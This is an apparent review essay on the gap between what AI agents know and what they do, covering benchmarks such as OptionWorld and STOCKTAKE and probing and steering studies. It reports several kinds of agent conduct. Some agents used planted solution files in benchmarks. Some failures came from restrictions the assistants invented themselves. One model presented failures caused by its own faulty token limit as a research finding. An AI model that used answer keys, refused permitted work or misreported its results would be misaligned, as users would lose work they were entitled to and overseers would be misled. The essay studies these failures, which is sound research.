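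Changing the file name is a more useful test of whether agents avoided the solution or just ignored it. When the researchers put the Terminal-Bench solution in a file called README.md, gpt-oss-120b interacted with it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly as often as with solution.sh. Opening a README doesn't look like cheating, so if the agents had been avoiding answer keys, they should have interacted with this file much more often. On SWE-Bench Verified, when the file name labeled it as the solution to that specific task, to be read first, agents interacted with it in 7.0% of runs, compared with 8.4% for SOLUTION.sh. Most of the agents that passed over the file on Terminal-Bench probably paid it no attention. The researchers made no such comparison on AppWorld, where the description was the most blatant and the agents used the solution least, so avoidance may still explain some of that result.

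Another experiment is harder to interpret. When the agent came across the information, the researchers inserted a message asking it to consider whether anything it had observed could be relevant. Interaction on Terminal-Bench rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. They take this to show that the model can use such information but needs a prompt to investigate it. However, the agent may also have read the message as permission. A tester could separate these explanations by telling the agent at the start that it may use anything it finds, without drawing its attention to anything in particular. A tester could also plant something useful that isn't an answer key, such as a note that the documentation gives the wrong address for a server.

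None of the models was among the strongest of 2026, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a current Claude or GPT model would ignore the same file. Newer versions did not always do better. GLM-4.7 interacted more often than GLM-4.5 on Terminal-Bench (49.9% against 35.2%) but less often on AppWorld (0.3% against 2.5%).

The research group Epoch AI found a related result in a benchmark where agents play the card game *Earthborne Rangers*. Agents normally take their own notes and learn their own lessons over ten games. In another version, they receive a guide with all the tactical and strategic advice an experienced player could think of. They achieved only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives with the guide. Epoch AI likens the guide to an answer key, but a player still has to apply the advice to each new situation, whereas an agent only has to run solution.sh. The small gain could therefore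 reflect weak play as much as neglected advice.

### Problems that nobody points out

Outside such experiments, useful information is rarely in a file with a helpful name, and it may become apparent only when someone compares two records that look harmless separately. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an October benchmark, tests agents as personal assistants in eight simulated 60-day lives. Each life contains 24 problems that the agent has to discover from daily events and records. In one problem, an insurer lists a premium as unpaid, although an earlier bank receipt shows that the user paid it. The agent has to connect the two records, consult both parties once it has permission, and protect the user's policy by day 37.

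Six systems went through every life three times. For each problem, Zhang and colleagues recorded how far the assistant got. The table gives the share of problems on which the assistant reached each stage.

| System | Opened a relevant record | Identified the problem | Had the evidence for it in time | Took a suitable action | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.1% | 80.7% | 77.8% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
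| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.5% | 86.3% | 78.1% | 57.1% | 48.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.9% | 60.2% | 54.9% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 81.4% | 63.0% | 54.3% | 40.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 56.2% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 30.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.8% | 58.9% | 50.2% | 28.0% | 23.6% |

GPT-6 Astra opened relevant records for fewer problems than DeepSeek V4 Pro but solved more. Its lead over the other models may not be due to the model alone, because it ran in OpenAI's Codex software and they ran in a shared program. Qwen3.8 Max solved 206 problems with 12,553 tool calls, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved 208 with 8,049. Over two-fifths of Qwen's additional calls only reported a risk or set a reminder to watch for something.

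Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a relevant record for 87.5% of the problems but identified only 56.2% of them. This resembles the gap between discovery and interaction, except that one relevant record often doesn't contain all the essential facts. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked which of those facts the assistant had obtained. In 49.5% of the 2,096 failures, it had all of them before the deadline. For some failures, they could also check the last input the model received while there was still time to act. In 35.5% of these, the input still contained all the facts, so their loss from the context window can't explain the failure.

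They then looked for the main cause of each failure, excluding 160 that were fully explained by ordinary limits such as quotas. Language models proposed the classifications, and people checked every one.

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Information never obtained, not combined or not retained | 30.2% |
| An available action not taken, or not adapted | 21.3% |
| A restriction that the assistant invented | 18.9% |
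| Losing track of what had changed or was finished | 6.4% |
| Errors in carrying out an action | 2.0% |
| Not clear from the record | 21.3% |

The largest category combines failures to gather information with failures to integrate it. The assistant could inspect only a limited number of records, but it could also learn what records contained by using a separate tool that compares two of them. In a review of 80 failures, the comparison tool would have supplied the missing facts in 15 cases. In five of those, the assistant had already used the tool to get new facts about a different problem.

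Zhang and colleagues also restarted a few failed runs from a saved point and supplied the missing facts. In one case, a contractor's buyout offer counted one campaign, but a ledger listed three renewals. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed all three times without help and succeeded all three times when given a table with the two records side by side. A second case gave the same result, but most outcomes in a third were too ambiguous to score. There were so few trials that the results show only that missing facts were the obstacle in some runs.

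Other assistants had the relevant facts but never followed up. In a simulated food business, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that an inspection overlapped with a pickup and tried to ask about it on day 10, but the contact was unavailable. By day 15 the contact was available, and the model's input still included both times and the user's wish to keep both appointments possible. The deadline was day 22, but the model never asked again.

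Assistants were much more reliable when a reply spelled out what to do next. The five systems in the shared program received 225 replies that asked for a specific correction or resolved only part of a problem, with enough time left to respond. They sent an acceptable follow-up in every case, and 200 of these problems ended in success. This fits the solution-injection study's explanation that models handle information they are waiting for better than information that should make them reconsider.

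Sometimes an assistant did respond to an observation but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one run, a simulated office rejected Qwen3.8 Max's request for a rent review because the evidence didn't match the procedure. The model guessed that another record was missing, though the rejection hadn't mentioned one, and saved a note to try again when it arrived. Five days later, the model reported that it hadn't retried because the record hadn't arrived.

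Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of a false note by planting one in the memory of an older model, Qwen3-Max. The note wrongly forbade contact with the people concerned. The model sent a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials with this note, 8 of 60 with a reworded version, and all 60 with a corrected one. When contact really was forbidden, it made no attempt in 360 trials. However, the model also resumed its inquiries with the false note still in place when the researchers reordered the records and told it explicitly that a temporary wait was over.

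### Finding the result that matters

Research requires similar judgement, since nobody labels the important result in a set of data. Epoch AI has tested this on its own staff's work. The October round gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the output by the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100% would mean it could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average of 65% for the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that required judgement.

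*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that six newer models again all fell short of the standard for employees, and that they struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks. We can't tell from such a score whether a model overlooked a result or considered it and misjudged its importance.

In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher who saw so many runs fail would have checked the limit first.

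## Correct diagnoses followed by poor decisions

An agent shows a knowing-doing gap when it states or holds a correct belief, such as an accurate diagnosis of a problem, but acts against it.

### Buttons that the model never pressed

An early measurement of the gap comes from Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, who credit two 2024 studies of models playing games with noticing it first. They used a bandit game, in which a player has 50 presses to spend on several buttons. Each button pays random rewards around its own unknown average. A standard strategy, called upper confidence bound or UCB, gives every button a score:

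average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of the current press and n is how often the player has already pressed that button. The player presses the button with the highest score. An untried button has n = 0 and therefore an infinite score, so the strategy tries every button once before repeating any.

The model, Gemma 2 27B, had to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and then choose, in 64 games. The researchers counted a calculation as correct if it put the right button on top. They called a press optimal if it was that button. They called it greedy if it was instead the best-scoring of the buttons already tried. These are the shares of all decisions in the conference version, by Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026):

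| | Greedy press | Optimal press | Other press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Wrong calculation | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The paper reports that 87% of the model's calculations were correct, although the top row of the table adds up to about 90%. According to the table, when the model calculated correctly, it made the greedy choice 64% of the time and the optimal choice 24% of the time.

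Under these definitions, a greedy press can be wrong only while some button is untried, because after that the best tried button is also the best overall. The model's mistake was to keep pressing familiar buttons when an untried one scored highest in its own calculation. In a sample response, it gives the untried buttons a score of infinity, notes that it will explore them later, and then concludes that green has the highest score, at about 1.47. The error appears in this written conclusion, before the model acts. When the researchers made the model press every button once at the start, it did nearly as well as UCB.

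This is good evidence that a model can do the right calculation and not act on it, but it concerns one kind of mistake by one model from 2024. Smaller models may not get the calculation right in the first place. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar three-button test on Qwen2.5-7B, which reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps and pressed the right button in 42% of those.

Models may also choose greedily because they sincerely mean to explore but are bad at picking experiments that would teach them something new. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. They had five frontier models choose which experiments to run next, using published results in place of a laboratory. The models' reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases, yet their choices clustered around candidates they had already tested. Removing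 the earlier results from the prompt restored exploration. This explanation is more plausible for a huge space of chemical combinations than for a row of buttons, where it is easy to see which ones are untried.

How much a model reasons before acting makes a large difference. For tasks that always require an external tool, *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measures the share of cases in which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. The result was 42.6 percentage points for the standard version of one large Qwen model and 2.0 for the version that reasons first. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also finds a mismatch between whether models believe they need a tool, as read from their activations, and whether they call one.

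### What an all-knowing reference hides

In the button game, a formula gives the right choice. Most business decisions have no such formula, so evaluators compare the agent with a reference policy, a computed strategy for the same task. If that policy has privileged information (facts hidden from the agent), evaluators can't tell from its lead alone how much is due to the agent lacking information and how much to the agent failing to act on what it knew.

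Suppose the robot at the two lockers reads a smudged label and correctly concludes that the key has a 0.7 probability of being in locker A. It opens B anyway, which scores 3 points on average. A reference that knows where the key is always scores 10, so the robot falls 7 points short on average. But the best choice given the robot's evidence is to open A, which scores 7 on average. Only 4 of the 7 missing points therefore come from acting against its belief, and the other 3 come from its uncertainty.

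Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, write this split as Δ = R + I, where

R = maxₐ E[v(a)] − E[v(chosen action)]

I = E[maxₐ v(a)] − maxₐ E[v(a)]

v(a) is the value of action a in a given state, and E is the average over the states the agent considers possible, weighted by the probabilities it assigns them. R is the loss from not taking the best action given the agent's beliefs, and I is the value of perfect information. In the locker example, R is 4 and I is 3. A fair reference policy uses only the information the agent has, so the comparison excludes I.

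Okcu and colleagues applied the formula to a small model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a grid to fetch a key and unlock a door. When the model reasoned before moving, R fell from 0.467 to 0.268. The total fell only from 0.681 to 0.582 because I rose by 0.1, so the total alone understates the improvement in R. These figures are rough because the researchers had to estimate the model's beliefs from its activations and its values from its own moves. The estimated values predicted only 29% of new moves without reasoning and 45% with it, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions.

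### A shop with six hidden problems

STOCKTAKE, the July 2026 benchmark by Deb and Krishnan, provides a fair reference for a much longer task. The agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks and tries to keep total cost down. It starts with 80 units and sells about 20 a week. Every week it reads a report, places one order (which may be for zero units) and has to write down its reasons. Six hidden processes affect its costs.

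| Hidden process | What can go wrong | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A short surge, a seasonal rise or a lasting decline | Noisy sales figures and a forecast |
| Supplier | It ships nothing, or closes for good | A scorecard that is one grade too favourable |
| Freight market | Rates rise to four times normal | A noisy price index |
| Port | Congestion or a customs hold | The number of days ships wait to dock |
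| Quality | 6% of units are defective | An inspection result: accept, marginal or reject |
| Suez Canal | It closes | Ship counts, which at first look the same in a false alarm |

Two features of the design make the reference computable. First, the six processes don't affect one another, so the reference can keep six small belief states instead of one enormous one. A separate program, called a Bayes filter, updates each belief state every week. Second, the agent's orders don't affect the processes. A number called the seed fixes every event and noisy reading in advance, so the agent and the reference face the same 26 weeks.

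The reference has no access to the hidden states. To choose an order, it draws about 200 possible futures from its beliefs, calculates what each candidate would cost in each future, and picks the cheapest. The candidates are ordering nothing, or ordering four or six weeks' demand by either of two routes from any supplier under contract, plus emergency measures when the relevant risk is high enough.

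At the other end of the scale is a rule that ignores all the symptoms and tops up to a fixed level every week. The level covers four weeks of average demand plus a safety margin, 20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × √4, or about 93 units. With C for total cost, the skill score is

skill = (C_rule − C_agent) / (C_rule − C_reference)

An agent's skill score is 0 if it does as well as the rule and 1 if it does as well as the reference. With one seed, the rule cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude Sonnet 5's skill score was 562 / 2,169 = 0.26, so it achieved about a quarter of the savings available from reading the symptoms.

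Two other measures use the written reasons. Detection lag is the number of weeks between the start of a problem and the agent's first mention of it. The knowing-doing rate is the share of correctly diagnosed problem weeks in which the agent ran out of stock:

KD = Pr(stockout in week t | the agent names a real problem in week t)

A small language model reads the reasons and lists the problems that the agent names as current.

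### One week's order

An agent that diagnoses the problem correctly must still weigh the benchmark's prices to decide what to order. Sea freight has a base price of $4 a unit and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit, arrives the following week and bypasses the port. Each missed sale costs $20, and each unit costs $1 a week while it is in transit or on the shelf.

Suppose an agent has just enough stock for this week and expects to sell 20 units next week, when a ship carrying 20 units is due. It correctly recognises that the port is congested and the ship will be a week late. A sea order placed now would arrive too late. Doing nothing would mean 20 missed sales, or $400, while flying in 20 units would cost $300. The agent should pay for air freight and save $100.

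If the agent instead has 20 spare units, the diagnosis is the same, but doing nothing no longer leads to missed sales. An air order would cost $300 and save only about $80 on a later sea order. Over-reacting would therefore lose about $220, roughly twice the $100 that under-reacting cost in the first case.

The right choice also depends on how likely the delay is. If the ship will be late with probability p, an agent without spare stock loses an average of 400p dollars by waiting. Flying the units in therefore pays off only when p is above about 0.75, or slightly less after counting the later saving. Ordering twenty extra units by sea four weeks before they are needed would be cheaper still, at about $80 in freight and $80 in holding costs.

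### Similar diagnoses, very different costs

Deb and Krishnan ran four models once on each of 50 seeds. They chose the seeds from a pool of 200, leaving out those where the rule and the reference cost nearly the same. In 12 seeds, the problems were short and separate. In 15 (the persistent-stress group in the table), a long spell of port congestion overlapped with rising demand. In the other 23, at least three problems coincided.

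| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems named | 88% | 88% | 84% | 87% |
| Average detection lag, in weeks | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average skill | 0.49 | 0.62 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| Seeds on which it beat the rule | 40 | 42 | 28 | 21 |
| Knowing-doing rate, all seeds | 34% | 26% | 26% | 24% |
| Knowing-doing rate, persistent stress | 43% | 37% | 40% | 34% |

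All four models identified most of the problems, usually in the week the problems began. Yet on average, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 spent more than a rule that ignored symptoms. DeepSeek's average skill was negative because of a few very expensive runs. Its median skill was 0.15, and it beat the rule on more than half the seeds. Grok's median skill, like its average, was negative.

The knowing-doing rate doesn't rank the models by skill. Grok 4.5 had the lowest rate but a negative skill score, because an agent can avoid empty shelves by paying too much for protection. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports a similar result for cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, the models' reasoning mentioned the correct next step but their decision didn't follow it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, but only because it committed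 to an action more readily, often the wrong one.

In one STOCKTAKE run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised that the Suez Canal had closed. Within two weeks it had fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flown in stock and ordered 80 more units. It did this even though it was selling about 20 units a week and already had 117 on the way. The closure lasted two weeks, and the run ended with a skill of −1.45.

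Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake on another seed. It noticed the port trouble in week 16 and skipped its sea order to wait for conditions to ease. In week 22 it had no stock left, but it reasoned that the 104 units in transit were more than enough and ordered nothing. Those units were stuck behind the congestion it had diagnosed. Its shelves were empty for four weeks in a row, while the reference kept placing modest orders that arrived once the port cleared. Claude could also overreact. On the nine seeds where it did worse than the rule, its air freight bill alone was larger than its excess cost, and about nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption.

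Deb and Krishnan say GPT-5.4 under-reacted because it often named quality problems but never ordered an inspection on 63% of the seeds that had such problems. At the benchmark's prices, skipping inspections may have been sensible. A batch of 20 units with 6% defects contains 1.2 bad units on average, each costing $15 to rework. An inspection costs $40 and recovers about 70% of the bad units, which saves roughly $13 in rework and prevents at most $17 in missed sales. The total benefit is at most about $30, so an inspection is worth its cost only for larger batches.

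### How much the agents knew

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models failed mainly in acting on their beliefs rather than in forming them. The low skill scores show that models wasted information they received, but some of that waste may have come from wrong beliefs that the detection measure can't identify.

Deb and Krishnan acknowledge that the reference has access to the true probabilities behind the simulation. For example, port congestion continues from one week to the next with probability 0.85, for up to eight weeks. The agents get only a description in words. An agent can identify the congestion at once and still badly misjudge how long it will last, which is a failure of what Endsley calls projection. Claude's mistake in week 22 looks more like a failure to combine two facts, the blocked port and the stock at sea, than a failure to act on what it had worked out.

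The detection measure also doesn't penalise false alarms, so an agent that named all six problems every week would have a perfect detection rate and a lag of zero. DeepSeek and Grok had the shortest lags and the lowest skill, as we would expect if they often diagnosed problems that didn't exist and paid to guard against them. The published figures don't rule this out. A researcher could check by counting each agent's false alarms.

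The severity of the problems distorts the knowing-doing rate. The agents ran out of stock in 24% to 34% of the problem weeks they diagnosed correctly, but in only 11% to 19% of those they missed, presumably because the worst weeks were both easier to notice and harder to get through. A shortage that follows a correct diagnosis may also result from an order placed weeks earlier, or from bad luck after a good order. Comparing the rate with how often the reference ran out of stock in the same weeks would help to separate bad luck from bad ordering.

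Finally, an agent's written reasons may not reflect the belief that drives its order. It may track a problem without mentioning it, in which case the detection rates are too low. It may also settle on an order first and justify it afterwards. Okcu and colleagues repeatedly interrupted gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, made it choose a move at once, and found that its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the reasoning contained an explicit decision, the choice had typically settled about 520 tokens earlier. But the text could still change the choice. When the researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in most cases, even when it had been at least 95% sure of its first choice. Akke and colleagues also found a fairly strong correlation, 0.76, between the beliefs models expressed in their reasoning and the experiments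 they chose.

### When the known facts settle the choice

STOCKTAKE can't show whether an agent's stated beliefs were enough to determine the right order. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) address this problem in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* by testing single decisions. They mostly tested fast systems that pick an action from a list without writing out any reasoning, along with one reasoning model, GPT-6.1. At 19,663 points in simulated households, customer-service cases and other tasks, they asked each system for the next action and, separately, about relevant facts, such as whether its last action had succeeded.

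For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of the wrong actions came at points where the system had answered every factual question correctly. These percentages alone don't show a large gap between knowing and doing, because a system that nearly always reads the situation correctly will make most of its mistakes after a correct reading. GPT-6.1 answered all the factual questions correctly at 94% of the points. It made far fewer mistakes at those points, choosing wrongly at 10.5% of them compared with 29.9% of the rest. In the three simulators where the researchers could calculate the consequences exactly, between 34% and 96% of GPT-6.1's "wrong" actions after a correct reading were as good as the official answer.

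The questions may also have left out something the decision required. Under a test from Li and colleagues, a set of facts is sufficient only if the same action is right in every situation that shares those facts. The robot can tell which locker to open if it knows what is written on the label, but not if it knows only that the label exists. Li and colleagues then generated 1,200 situations that pass the test. Each has four rules in order of priority, and the system must apply the first one whose condition holds. A log of events shows whether each condition holds. The table gives the share of correct decisions for GPT-6.1 and two of the fast systems.

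| What the system receives | JEV | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log | 79.1% | 79.7% | 92.8% |
| The log and its own earlier answers about the facts | 96.8% | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| The correct facts without the log | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

JEV and Qwen3.8-27B could read the facts from the log and could apply the rules to a list of facts, but they often failed when they had to do both at once. JEV's most common mistake was to skip a rule that applied and use a later one that also applied. Giving the systems a list of their own answers about the facts fixed most of these failures, even though the list added no new information.

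GPT-6.1 gained almost nothing from its own answers because most of its errors came from misreading the situation. It got all four relevant facts right and still chose wrongly in only 26 of the 1,200 situations (about 2%). The knowing-doing gap can therefore be very small when a model reasons first and the facts determine the choice.

Outside such artificial cases, an agent may know all the facts and still lack a plan. In 644 situations from a simulated household, giving JEV the correct facts about where things were and what it had already done raised its accuracy by 5.3 points, while telling it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or taking it to an appliance, raised it by 16.3 points. JEV had answered most of the factual questions almost perfectly but identified the right sub-goal only 67% of the time.

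## Looking inside the model for information it does not use

An agent's written reasons may not reflect the belief behind its decision, so some researchers instead examine the numbers the model computes as it reads. At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations or a hidden state, which later layers take as input. If these numbers encode a fact that the agent neither states nor acts on, the agent must have gathered the fact and failed at a later step.

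### Reading a fact from the activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a hidden state h. It multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds everything up:

score = w · h + b

Suppose a language model controls the robot at the two lockers. A researcher runs it through 1,000 corridors, half with a label naming locker A and half with a label naming locker B, and saves the hidden state h just before each choice. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only w and b until the score is positive for A and negative for B. The researcher then tests the probe on corridors left out of the training. The weights w also define a direction in the space of activations, and moving h in that direction raises the score.

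With several thousand weights, a probe may learn a pattern that has little to do with the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on random labels, with each word always keeping the same label. Only the probe itself can learn such labels. The difference between the two scores is the selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

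A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means we can't tell whether the probe found the fact or relied on something irrelevant.

Other controls test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), success rates differed by position in the text, so a probe could have predicted success from a hidden state's position alone. The researchers trained comparison probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and the probes trained on the real labels still did better. A researcher can also train the same classifier on the raw input. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the model may only be passing its input along.

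Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the activations contain the information. The label's text is in the robot's prompt, so the activations would probably contain it even if the robot always opened locker A regardless of the label.

### Changing the activations

To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and watch what it does. In steering, they add a multiple of some direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

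h′ = h + αw

where α sets the strength. If pushing the robot's hidden state towards "B" makes it open locker B, and a random push of the same size doesn't, then the direction can influence the choice. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives a clear positive case, in which adding one direction reliably changed the language a model wrote in.

A negative result is harder to interpret, because the direction that best detects a fact may not be the one that best changes it. Suppose one activation holds the fact plus some noise, and another holds only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But when the fact changes, only the first activation moves, so the natural direction is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) also disturbs the second activation, which is unrelated to the fact. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*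 (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found this mismatch in three models, comparing directions at steering strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the natural direction than the best probing direction was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

Deleting the probe's direction has a similar problem. If the model stores the fact twice, deleting one copy may do nothing or may break the computation that uses that copy, but the fact is still there either way. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained new probes after such deletions in small models that tracked things like the depth of nested brackets. The new probes recovered the original accuracy in every case. Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe could beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy as a result,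 but lost less than 3% when the same number of random directions were deleted. Some of the representations had looked unused when Jiang deleted only one direction.

Steering can also mislead when it succeeds, since it may act through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

### What players inferred and how they played

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, combined probes and steering in three games where a player has to infer something hidden:

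- In a repeated matrix game, two players each choose A or B every round. The model sees the payoffs and all past moves, but not the probabilities with which its opponent chooses.
- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players hold one card each from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, three of four players know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and they then vote on who doesn't know it.

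Sobotka and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, taken at the last token before the model chose its move. They also asked each model the same questions in words. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers could not train an ordinary probe and used a cruder method.

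They then gave a linear classifier the raw moves and payoffs. It did nearly as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, a task close to counting past moves. But it performed near chance at identifying the game's Nash equilibrium (the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone) and which of two types the opponent was. The model had evidently done some of the computation needed to derive those two facts.

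The decoded beliefs were fragile. When the model had to match the opponent's moves to one of two stated strategies, probes on the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time. When the strategies also depended on whether a round was "red" or "blue", accuracy fell below 65%. Beliefs also responded less to new evidence as games went on. If one type plays A with probability 0.28 and the other with probability 0.63, seeing an A should multiply the odds of the first type by 0.28/0.63, or about 0.44. Llama's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. Sobotka and colleagues call these failures an observation-belief gap. In terms of the three stages, they are failures of integration.

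The paper also reports a belief-action gap. In around 70% of matrix game trials, where chance is 50%, steering along the probe's direction moved a model's choices closer to what it would do if the new belief were true. For gpt-oss 20B at poker, the figure was about 50%.

They then compared each model's payoff with what it would have earned by choosing the best action for its decoded belief. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy scores 100, Llama scored 34 but would have scored about 97 by acting on its decoded belief. Across the three models, acting on decoded beliefs would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. The models would also have done better by acting on their stated beliefs.

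This is a large loss, but much of it may have nothing to do with beliefs about the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs independently at random, and in half of all games made this way, one action is better whatever the opponent does. In their sample prompt, B yields 9.6 or 7.9 and A yields 4.2 or 4.4. B is the right choice whatever the player believes about the opponent, so a player who chooses A has failed to compare the payoffs. The models also favoured the letter A. They often gave it a probability above 0.9 when it was the best choice, but were much less decisive when B was. When the researchers swapped the order of the actions, the preference followed the letter. A fairer measure of the belief-action gap would use only games in which the best action depends on the opponent's strategy.

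Newer models did better. GPT-5.4 mini would have gained by acting on its stated beliefs in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. Models that reasoned before answering mostly lost the letter bias.

### Agents that go round in circles

Matrix games need no planning. To test whether agents can evaluate their options over many steps, *Represented but Not Used* uses a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In the grid, the agent sees only the four neighbouring cells, but its prompt includes a map of everything it has found so far. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on 12.6% of maps and went back and forth between moves at least once on 81.2% of maps.

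The researchers trained probes to read the value of each option. In the grid, the value is the remaining distance to the goal after each move, counting unexplored cells as free. In WebShop, it is the average final reward, estimated from 40 continuations in which the agent clicks on a product and then carries on as usual. The table shows how often the agent and the probe picked the better option.

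| | Both right | Only probe right | Only agent right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

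The researchers call this value-policy dissociation. In the grid, the probe was right in nearly every case, including those where the shortest route required a detour and a simple distance rule would have failed. In WebShop, the agents picked the better product only 49% to 55% of the time, about chance level, while the probes were right in 80% to 84% of cases. But the probes were trained on the correct answers, which the agents never received. Training a linear classifier on the grid map itself would show how much of the planning the probe could have learned to do.

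Steering along the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects. The researchers therefore looked for the direction in which activations move when an option's value changes. In the grid, they took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked, and recorded the changes in the decoded values, Δv, and in the hidden state, Δh. They then fitted a matrix B so that

Δh ≈ B · Δv

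To make an agent favour a move, the researchers chose the change in value they wanted and added B times that change to the hidden state, a method they call Natural Value Transport. It shifted preferences much more consistently than the probe's direction did, especially in later layers. Random directions and versions with scrambled pairings did not have the same effect.

They then let the probe choose the better option and used the new method to push the agent towards it. Across 100 maps, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, GPT-OSS-20B's from 58% to 64% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 59% to 68%. Average rewards in WebShop rose by 0.03 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the improvement in the grid may have come instead from the software replacing moves into known obstacles with the probe's best valid move. Even with steering, Qwen2.5-7B failed on 70% of maps, although its probe had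 ranked the right move first in 98% of the cases tested.

### Needing a calculator and using one

Deciding whether to use a tool is a simpler choice, and researchers can probe a model for both whether it needs the tool and whether it decides to use it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* counts a tool as necessary for a model if the model gets the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. Four small models had access to a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. Their decisions didn't match their needs on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B mostly failed to use the calculator when it needed it, while Qwen3-8B mostly used it when it didn't.

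One probe predicted whether the model needed the tool, and another predicted whether the model would use it. Both worked reasonably well on arithmetic, but need was harder to predict for the factual questions. The researchers compared the two probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The directions partly lined up in some middle layers, particularly in the Qwen models, but were nearly at right angles in the last layers at the final token, where the next word is determined. In those layers of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the similarity was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for the factual questions.

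The researchers conclude that most mistakes arise between recognising the need and acting on it. The angle between the probes is weak evidence for this. The correlation between need and use works out at only about 0.22 for Qwen3-8B's arithmetic and 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B's. Probes trained to predict two loosely related things tend to point in different directions, so the angle may largely reflect this low correlation.

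A more useful test is to let the need probe decide whether the model calls the tool. When software forced or blocked calls according to the probe, Qwen3-8B's mismatch on arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. However, never using the calculator would have cut it to about 14%, because this model seldom needed one. Llama-3.1-8B's result is more convincing, because its mismatch fell from 37.8% to 14.8%, whereas never using the calculator would have raised it to about 41%.

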